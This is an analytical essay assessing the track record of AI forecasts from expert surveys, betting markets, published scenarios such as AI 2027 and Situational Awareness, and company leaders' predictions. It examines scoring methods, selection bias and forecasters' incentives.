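The Forecasting Research Institute began its LEAP surveys in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many quantities, panelists give their median forecast and their 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

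The experts disagree a great deal. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and people had solved only one by 2025. Across all questions where panelists could express uncertainty, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Quoting only the panel's median leaves out both.

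The panel's forecasts look low against the events of 2026:

| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score in 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
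| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | \$90 billion (superforecasters) | \$100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath and revenue outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review by a member of the panel. The typical member of the public expected only 50% on FrontierMath by 2030.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert did not expect an AI system to score 33% on it until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released nine days before the survey closed, reached that score within weeks of the survey. The test is coarse, however. A commenter on the Institute's article pointed out that it had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four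 best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than those models had together.

The forecasts of time horizons can be compared with a simple trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every four months, the pace that the co-authors of *AI 2027* were citing that April, it would reach

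$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/4} \approx 6.4 \text{ hours}$$

by the end of December. The median expert's 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR published the result of 3 hours 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, while the survey was still open. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October considered that on track. The trend rule looks better than the panel here too, but its answer depends on which stretch of the past one extrapolates. With a doubling time of five and a half months, it gives 4.3 hours.

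The revenue result does not depend heavily on accounting, although the \$100 billion combines figures from two companies that count cloud sales differently. If OpenAI's method reduced Anthropic's \$65 billion by the same proportion as it reduces OpenAI's September figure, from \$70 billion to almost \$50 billion, Anthropic's figure would be about \$46 billion. The two companies' total would still exceed the superforecasters' \$90 billion.

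When a quantity keeps rising, we can tell that a forecast for December was too low as soon as the quantity passes it, but we can't tell that one was too high until December. Underestimates therefore make up a larger share of the misses found by reviews published in October than they will in a January review. Todd's own forecast of \$225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue looks too high, but it could not yet count as a miss. The panel's FrontierMath forecast of 75% in 2030 is still too low, since the score reached 94% in 2026 and can't fall unless the test changes. But the title's "almost everyone" rests partly on the questions that happened to settle early.

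Panelists have raised their forecasts of AI's impact. In the April survey, experts and superforecasters again rated the impact AI would have by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which more than halved the gap between the groups. Moving towards the evidence is good practice, but nobody can yet tell whether they moved far enough.

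At launch, the Forecasting Research Institute misread and misreported the answers to one of the questions that experts will settle by vote. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would describe the pace of AI progress in 2030. Readers objected, and the Institute revised both its report and its announcement, according to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*.

### A mathematics problem for 2054

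Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its fourth survey, from 2024. According to Todd, the researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median forecast for when AI would first solve one of the seven was therefore about 28 years too late. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

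Measuring the error in years makes the forecast sound more certain than it was, since a median of 2054 means only a 50% chance of a solution by then. If the chance was the same every year, that implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Others gave higher odds. In August and September 2025, the experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027. Todd gave 7% for the same period. This miss would mean little by itself, but the same forecasters were also too low on FrontierMath and programming.

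Seventeen Metaculus forecasters answered a stricter question, and their median was December 2035. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude, so the Riemann proof doesn't meet the first condition. Journals can take years to publish a proof, so some of these forecasters may have expected one much earlier than their dates suggest.

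Surveys of researchers have weaknesses that a larger sample doesn't remove. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that optimists about AI may be more likely to take part and that question wording can change the answers substantially. Too many optimists can't explain why the forecast date for mathematics was too late, because they would have made it earlier. The review also notes that the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The shift may reflect the release of ChatGPT, but AI Impacts also invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two.

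### Betting markets

The price of a bet that pays \$1 if an event happens is roughly the probability bettors give it. Calibration studies of betting markets that report AI questions separately are hard to find, so readers have to judge the markets' AI forecasts by their record on other subjects.

The broadest evidence comes from a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which covered about a million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts can be well calibrated over a million questions and still be poorly calibrated on a particular subject, because errors can cancel out, as they did on a smaller scale in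 the Metaculus tournament.

Markets do well where questions repeat and measurements are reliable. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, studied five years of bets on the exchange Kalshi about the next day's highest temperature in seven American cities. By the end of the first hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast. The public forecast then moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it. Weather bettors find out every day whether they were right, but people betting on which company will have the best AI at the end of the year find out only once a year.

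On elections, which are also infrequent, markets have less of an advantage. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming that Mary Peltola would win Alaska, where the result was still too close to call. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and did the scoring. If the two sets of probabilities typically differed by eight percentage points, MacKay's formula gives a standard deviation of up to $0.08/\sqrt{16} = 0.02$ for the gap between the two scores. The actual gap was 0.015, so luck could easily explain it. The races also weren't independent, because a national swing toward one party affects them all.

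Anyone could start studying AI betting markets by recording the price of every settled contract a fixed number of days before it ended and comparing those prices with the outcomes. The study would need many contracts, because among 100 independent contracts priced at 70%, luck alone would typically move the share that pay out 4.6 percentage points away from 70%. AI contracts are far from independent, since a single new model can decide the monthly, quarterly and year-end markets on which company leads.

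### Bets by people who may already know

OpenAI employees may know the next model's release date while other people are guessing. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet within the previous week that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than \$13,000. The bets added to suspicions that some accounts belong to employees of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Companies have long banned employees from trading shares on confidential information, and more were making sure the ban also covered prediction markets.

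The winnings are not proof. People noticed these accounts because they won, and a bettor could have guessed the date from rumours.

If insiders do bet, the price becomes more accurate. Suppose outsiders give a release this week a 30% chance, and an employee who knows it is coming buys until the price reaches 80 cents. A reader who looks up the price now has a much better forecast. If the model is then released, the Brier score of that forecast is 0.04 instead of 0.49.

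The people who sold to the employee pay for this improvement. Suppose that of every 100 possible buyers, 10 are insiders who buy only if the release is coming, while the other 90 buy either way. The probability of a release, given that somebody has just bought, is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 100}{0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 90} = 32\%$$

To break even, a seller must ask for 32 cents instead of 30, or 46 cents if half the possible buyers were insiders. Ordinary bettors who understand this will offer everybody worse prices or stop betting. The market may then have too little trading to give a useful price, even when no insider is betting. Employees may also be able to influence the event itself. For example, an employee who had bet against a December release would gain from a delay.

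Inside knowledge makes markets more accurate on imminent releases than on distant ones. Employees know what their company plans to launch next week, but nobody at Anthropic or Google knows which company will have the better model in a year. A market's good record on release dates is therefore weak evidence that its price for next year's leader is reliable.

### What people missed, and what nobody asked

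The direction of the errors depended on the subject and, for money, on the period:

| Subject | Metaculus, to 2023 | 2022 tournament, to 2025 | AI Digest survey, 2025 | LEAP, 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | too low | too low | two close, two too low, one too high | too low |
| Revenue and other economic measures | slightly too high | no result reported | far too low | too low |
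| Computing power | too high | no result reported | not asked | not yet due |
| Attention to AI | too high (papers) | no result reported | too high (public concern) | no result reported |

Forecasters' most consistent error has been to underestimate test scores, but a reader shouldn't automatically raise every forecast to correct for it. AI Digest's respondents expected rapid progress and were about right on average, so raising forecasts from people like them could make those forecasts less accurate. The change in the second row is recent. Before 2023 the leading AI companies had little revenue, and the economic questions were about technology companies in general. Effects on the wider economy have been easier to predict. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there has been none.

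Almost none of these questions concern rivalry between companies. AI Digest asked for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. LEAP has asked about the value per employee of the top AI companies taken together, and about hiring at 15 technology companies as a group. A forecaster could have predicted the combined revenue for the summer of 2026 perfectly and still have believed that OpenAI was earning more than Anthropic.

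The trend rule can also be tested on the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from \$1 billion to \$9 billion during 2025. Subtracting that \$9 billion from the three companies' total leaves about \$21 billion, nearly all of it from OpenAI, which had started the year at \$5.5 billion. If both companies had grown at the same rates in 2026, each would have reached about \$80 billion in December. In January, the rule would have predicted a tie at the end of the year, while a no-change forecast would have had OpenAI earning more than twice as much as Anthropic. The rule would have correctly predicted that Anthropic was catching up but underestimated how fast, because Anthropic was already ahead by the end of July.

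That calculation is easy to make now that the outcome has made revenue growth look important. In January a careful forecaster would have had good reason to reject it, because the trend rule required Anthropic to grow ninefold again, and technology companies with more than \$1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double it in a year. Nobody in these surveys had to choose between the trend and that base rate for a single company, so their results can't show which one a reader should have trusted.

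## How published scenarios, yearly prediction lists and company heads have done

The surveys and tournaments included hardly any questions about which AI company would lead. People who publish forecasts under their own names choose what to predict, and a few predicted how far ahead the leader would be. Many also grade their own forecasts, so readers have to check how the grades were decided as well as the grades themselves.

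### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI automates programming and then AI research. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's numbers with events up to the end of 2025. It gives each measure a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 0.5 means that the world moved half as fast as the scenario.

OpenAI was valued at \$300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had valuations reaching \$500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, which is between 0.33 and 0.5 times the predicted pace. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gave the official grade as 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

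OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about \$20 billion, slightly more than the \$18 billion in the scenario. The scenario forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research.

That 17% is misleading, as Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained in the same discussion, because they now think they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in April 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had believed AI made research 10% faster in April and would make it 30% faster by December. If they later decided the true figures were 0% and 13%, the speedup would have grown by 13 of the 20 percentage points they expected, a pace of 65%. Measured from their mistaken starting value of 10%, it would have grown by only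 3 of the 20, a pace of 15%.

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories, such as revenue or computing power, and then across them, which gave 58–66%, and they summarise this as about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged 53%, and counting computing power as one of six categories would lower the overall average to 61%. The authors prefer averaging by category because they are mainly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not about the amount.

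This choice changes the dates a reader would take from the grade. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to far surpassing humans during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, so the process would start in December 2027 and, by the same calculation, end in mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from May 2027 to July 2028. The grading report gives slightly later dates than the 65% figure implies, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, based on the expectation that growth in computing power and research staff will slow.

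A pace below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the authors were wrong because, as Todd notes, they wrote *AI 2027* as the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with grades for those already due, gives 2028 as the authors' rough median at the time. Arrival in the middle of 2028 would mean a pace of about 60%, so the February grade was close to what their median implied.

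On 16 August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published a new assessment on the AI Futures Project's blog that put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the rise is real, since the scenario had the largest AI company earning \$38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around \$65 billion. But the new assessment also dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 forecasts of computing power, so acceleration can't explain the whole difference between the two grades.

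The biggest error in August was about public attention to AI, which had barely changed in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. One author conceded that someone with no other evidence should trust the survey over the authors' impressions.

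### How far ahead the leader was

"AI 2027" put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. In February its team judged the real lead among the top American companies to be zero to two months. For somebody choosing between AI companies, the size of the lead matters more than the overall pace. A company with a six-month lead can release a mediocre model and stay first, but almost any rival's launch can end a one-month lead, as happened on Arena in 2026.

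The grade doesn't identify the leader, and it may also miss models that companies don't release. In the discussion below it, a reader of the AI Futures Project suggested that customers were getting the best programming models about a month after the companies' own staff, while the scenario had led the reader to expect a gap of at least four months. One of the authors agreed. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview had a restricted release, which FutureSearch compared to a passage in the scenario, set in January 2027, in which the leading company keeps its model internal. A small gap between released models is weak evidence about the gap between unreleased ones.

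### Matching events to a story

An independent tracker run by someone in Hamburg divides *AI 2027* into 53 predictions. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The predictions that were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track make up 51% of the list, or 87% if the emerging and not yet testable ones are excluded.

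Neither figure can be compared with the authors' 65%, which measures speed, not the share of predictions that came true. The tracker also has no status for a prediction that is simply wrong. "Behind" implies that the event is still coming, so the tracker can't record that the leader's advantage was smaller than predicted. It isn't fully independent either, since its maintainer checks the verdicts against the authors' grading where possible.

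With a story, a grader also has to decide which event matches which passage. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in programming and reasoning. FutureSearch matched this to a passage set in late 2025, in which training to write code also makes a model a good hacker. On that reading, the event came a few months late. The tracker's maintainer matched it to a more advanced model in the scenario's early 2027, which makes it almost a year early.

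FutureSearch's other matches are looser. In the scenario, "AI safety sympathizers" lose their jobs or influence in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with February 2026, when the American defence secretary designated all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two events share a political logic, but hardly anyone who read the passage in 2025 would have expected the government to blacklist a leading AI company. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many of a story's details were right, or how close they were.

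### The scenario that came before

*AI 2027* got attention partly because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends the new scenario because of the earlier essay, which it describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote the essay.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo reviews his earlier predictions with an interviewer. He correctly predicted that AI models would run longer before answering and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He also predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and says the number is already in the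 billions. He was wrong that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, and says he "basically missed" on propaganda. He had expected AI to flood politics with it and to split liberals and conservatives into separate online worlds.

Kokotajlo says he was partly lucky to get the exact years right. The essay is also weaker evidence of skill because most readers found it only after much of it had come true. *AI 2027* is a better test, since he published it after the essay had made him known. Its forecasts were good on revenue and fairly good on speed, but bad on the gap between competitors.

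### Sixty-nine predictions for the next year

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them itself in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions graded through the 2026 edition, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. There is no sign of improvement, since with half credit the 2018 predictions scored 44% and the 2025 predictions 45%.

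The authors' breakdown by topic covers the editions from 2018 to 2024 and includes 57 of the 59 predictions in them:

| Topic | Predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
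| Safety | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Media | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The forecasters conclude from this that they are better at predicting technology and the people who build it than at predicting dealmakers and governments. There are too few predictions to support much of that conclusion. If every prediction had a 53% chance of being a hit, the overall rate in those years, a topic with four predictions would still have at most one hit more than a quarter of the time. The policy predictions also don't fit the conclusion, because only one of the six missed outright.

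The authors think most of their missed predictions got the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than \$1 billion on training a single model also came true too late. To their credit, the authors don't use this as an excuse, and say forecasts with a one-year deadline should be marked down for being early.

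Other misses got the trend right but the company wrong, such as a prediction about Apple and AI that runs on people's own devices. The report's definition of a partial hit includes "the right trend through the wrong actor", so some of these errors could earn half credit. Half credit may be reasonable in a review of the whole field, but the 48% is a better guide to forecasts of which company will lead, because naming the wrong company is then a complete miss.

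Whether 48% is good depends on how likely the events were, and nobody recorded estimates of that at the time. The authors argue that most were improbable, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. If the typical event had a 20% chance, guessing would have produced about 14 hits, and 33 would be very impressive. If the typical chance was 50%, guessing would have produced about 34.

Some predictions are also harder to get right than they look because they contain two claims. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and would affect the 2026 election results. In *The Calls We Got Right*, it says the first part came true but counts the prediction as only a partial hit because of the second. If the two parts were independent and each had a 60% chance of coming true, the chance of both coming true was 36%.

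### *Situational Awareness* after two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. It predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and an arms race between the United States and China. AI did much of the grading in both two-year assessments of the essay. For the first, in March 2026, a person supplied the prompts and framing, Anthropic's Claude wrote the substantive analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds.

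Claude called Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction the clearest miss. He had predicted an annual rate of \$100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest figure available in March was \$60 billion. Readers objected that this was within a factor of two with three months left, and the person responsible softened the wording. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached \$100 billion together, though neither had alone, so the prediction came true almost on time if their revenue is combined.

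The second grading, from the middle of 2026, also relied heavily on Claude for research and drafting, but a person reviewed the sources and took responsibility for the verdicts. Three of the eight predictions were on track: that models would outperform college graduates, that computing power and algorithms would keep improving at the predicted rates, and that investment would soar. Two were open, including general intelligence by 2027, and two were too distant to grade. Only one was marked wrong, the prediction that open-weight models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. Chinese open-weight models were then three to six months behind.

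A commenter disputed that verdict because investors were still investing heavily in the leading companies and evidently believed their lead would last. The grader replied that a company can be first without its lead lasting, and that only a lasting lead would keep a technology from rivals. The grader had also written down in advance, as few others have, that the verdict would change if the gap widened past about 18 months for two generations of models.

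Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both overestimated how far the leading companies would pull ahead of their rivals. Two scenarios by people with similar backgrounds are a limited sample, but they give some reason to be suspicious of new forecasts of a large and lasting lead.

### "90 percent of the code"

At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes both statements. The first is a forecast with a deadline of 10 September 2025. The second claims only a possibility, so almost nothing could refute it.

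Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code, whoever wrote it. In September Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

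Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, judged the prediction against Anthropic's own code, a more generous standard, and still found it probably false. Its reviewer estimated AI's share of the company's code at about 50% in October 2025, counting only code that engineers merged into shared projects. The reviewer took Amodei's words to imply a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months, and estimated that a sceptical forecast would have beaten his by a little over one bit. One bit is a factor of two in the probability given to the actual outcome, so the sceptic would have given it slightly more than 70%, compared with Amodei's 35%. A single result like this is only weak evidence that the sceptic is the better forecaster.

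Later figures for Anthropic measure different things:

| Period | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 50% | merged code, as Redwood Research estimated |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | code written "with Claude Code assistance" |
| January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" | code across the company, according to Boris Cherny of Anthropic |
| May 2026 | over 80% | code merged into the production codebase |
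| September 2026 | over 90% | contributions to the codebase |

The first January figure comes from Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, and Fortune (2026) quotes Cherny, who created Claude Code. The May figure is from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The September figure is from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If the May and September measures are comparable, Anthropic passed 90% about 14 to 18 months after the prediction, instead of three to six. Counting more kinds of code gives an earlier date. The Decoder (2026) used "over 90%" in its headline about the report behind the May figure.

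The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI helps, because AI can easily produce large amounts of low-value code. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter. If they still write as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would have been about 87% in the second quarter and 98% in the third. Redwood Research's reviewer guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

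Most outside graders were harsh. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Claude itself to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Taylor called the prediction false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. That seems too strict, because lines are the most natural reading of "90 percent of the code". Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the prediction by someone who had expected to laugh at it, concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly in being too facile. The fairest verdict is that the prediction was false by its deadline on either reading, but came true about a year late on the narrower one.

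### Musk, Altman and a few others

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Taylor grades this mostly false but says it is hard to evaluate because AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public list of prominent predictions, counts it as a plain miss.

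In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". This claim is more extreme than his earlier one, and its deadline is the end of 2026. It would be false if some person still beat every AI system at even one task. "For sure" amounts to 100%, and the log score gives an infinite penalty to a 100% forecast that fails. If he had said "probably" in 2025, the penalty would be far smaller. Musk's record on this subject is therefore one miss and one forecast that comes due within weeks, and he stated the second with more confidence than the first.

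Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as missed too, but the case for a miss is weaker here. Altman said only that it might happen, and businesses were paying for agents that do programming work: Claude Code was bringing in more than \$500 million a year by September 2025. Nobody set a threshold for deciding whether such agents had materially changed those businesses' output.

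Some bold predictions did better. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called that "pure fantasy", according to Todd. In September 2026, about 14 months after Schmidt's forecast, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of demanding tasks by the end of 2025.

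Very few of these people gave a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a certain line of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None of them did, so his Brier score is 0.36. The LEAP experts gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2027. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the experts' score is 0.81, which is worse than McLau's even though his prediction missed its date.

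### Whether company heads were only slightly too optimistic

Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026 ranks groups by how far off their forecasts were. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when they predict something within six months, readers should expect it in six to 18.

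Amodei's prediction fits this rule if it was about Anthropic's code, and the rule would have been useful to anyone who applied it in March 2025. But Todd worked it out after seeing the results, and the upper end of the range it allows is three times the lower end. If "next year" can mean up to three years, Musk's 2024 prediction, which failed in 2025, could still count as correct until 2027.

By contrast, nine of the twelve predictions about 2025 that Taylor grades overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was partly right and one was right. The two reviews found opposite errors largely because they sampled different people. Survey organisers put the same question to everyone on a panel, including people who expect little to happen. Taylor collected notable public predictions, and notes that people who make such predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results.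 AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and for the same reason only one of its five settled forecasts was correct.

Selection bias particularly affects the track records of company heads. Someone who expected slow progress would be less likely to found an AI company or raise billions for it, so company heads as a group will look perceptive when progress is fast and foolish when it is slow, whatever they know. A fair test would need every dated prediction by every head of a leading company, including companies that have since fallen behind, over periods of both fast and slow progress.

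The groups also answered different questions. Superforecasters and experts estimated test scores and revenue, which rose faster than nearly everyone expected. Company heads mostly talked about what AI would do to work and society, where effects have been slower. Todd's finding is good evidence against dismissing company heads' forecasts as hype. It is much weaker evidence that company heads know more than the experts, and it doesn't help readers choose between company heads who each predict that their own company will win.

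### Who grades, and what they stand to gain

Not all forecasters who grade themselves have been lenient. *AI 2027* preferred the averaging method that gave it 65% over one that gave 84%, and published the numbers behind both. The *State of AI Report* publishes a reason for every verdict and never edits the original wording of its predictions. Amodei, by contrast, declared success in an interview and qualified the claim only when his interviewer pressed him. An outsider can correct a lenient grade using written criteria and published reasons, which an interview doesn't provide.

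Company heads have the strongest motive to exaggerate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised \$141 billion by October 2026. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would improve itself. A claim that Claude already writes nearly all of Anthropic's code supports that plan. Anthropic has the same motive to exaggerate the figure in its prospectus, but it risks being sued if it misleads investors there. Redwood Research's reviewer likewise believes precise statements in Anthropic's technical documents but gives little weight to Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks.

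FutureSearch sells forecasts, so it needs customers to think that it forecasts well. Astral Codex Ten reports that it claims to be beating the stock market. It was also the most cautious of the forecasters who estimated for *AI 2027* when a superhuman coder would arrive. The other contributors moved towards FutureSearch's date during 2025, and two of them moved away again in early 2026. FutureSearch can therefore claim credit for its caution if progress is slow and for its part in the scenario if progress is fast. Only the dates it forecast itself, first 2032 and then 2031, can count for or against it.

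A good record brings the AI Futures Project influence. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and senators have more reason to listen to someone whose earlier scenario came true. The people who run trackers and scorecards want readers, as the second person to grade *Situational Awareness* acknowledged.

Harsh grading may also discourage specific predictions. Redwood Research's reviewer worried that criticising Amodei would teach other company heads to avoid them, and promised to praise those who make them. Amodei himself has kept making such predictions. In January 2026 he said that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most of the work of software engineering, a period that ends in January 2027.

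## Testing a forecast before its outcome is known

Nobody can grade Amodei's latest prediction about software engineers until January 2027, and FutureSearch's pick of Anthropic won't be settled for a few weeks. Readers can look for faults in a forecast while they wait. Forecasters may give probabilities that contradict each other, revise them more than the news justifies, or ignore an event they had said would change their minds. Researchers can also score forecasts against other forecasts and test AI forecasters on questions from the past. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass most of these tests, so the tests are more useful for exposing bad forecasts than for identifying good ones.

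### Probabilities that contradict each other

If exactly one company will be first on a leaderboard, a forecaster's probabilities for all possible winners must add up to 100%. Suppose a commentator says in separate interviews that Anthropic has a 60% chance, Google 50% and OpenAI 30%. A bettor could sell the commentator three bets, each paying \$1 if the named company wins, for 60, 50 and 30 cents. The bettor collects \$1.40 and pays out at most \$1, so the commentator loses at least 40 cents whoever wins.

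The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. If a forecaster gives Anthropic a 60% chance of leading the Artificial Analysis index and a 70% chance of having the highest revenue, the chance of both is at most 60%. It is also at least 30%, because the chance that Anthropic misses at least one is no more than 40% plus 30%, or 70%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency as the largest profit a trader can guarantee by trading against its probabilities. The probabilities are treated as prices in a market where each trade moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p$ gains $\ln(p/p_0)$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$ dollars if it doesn't.

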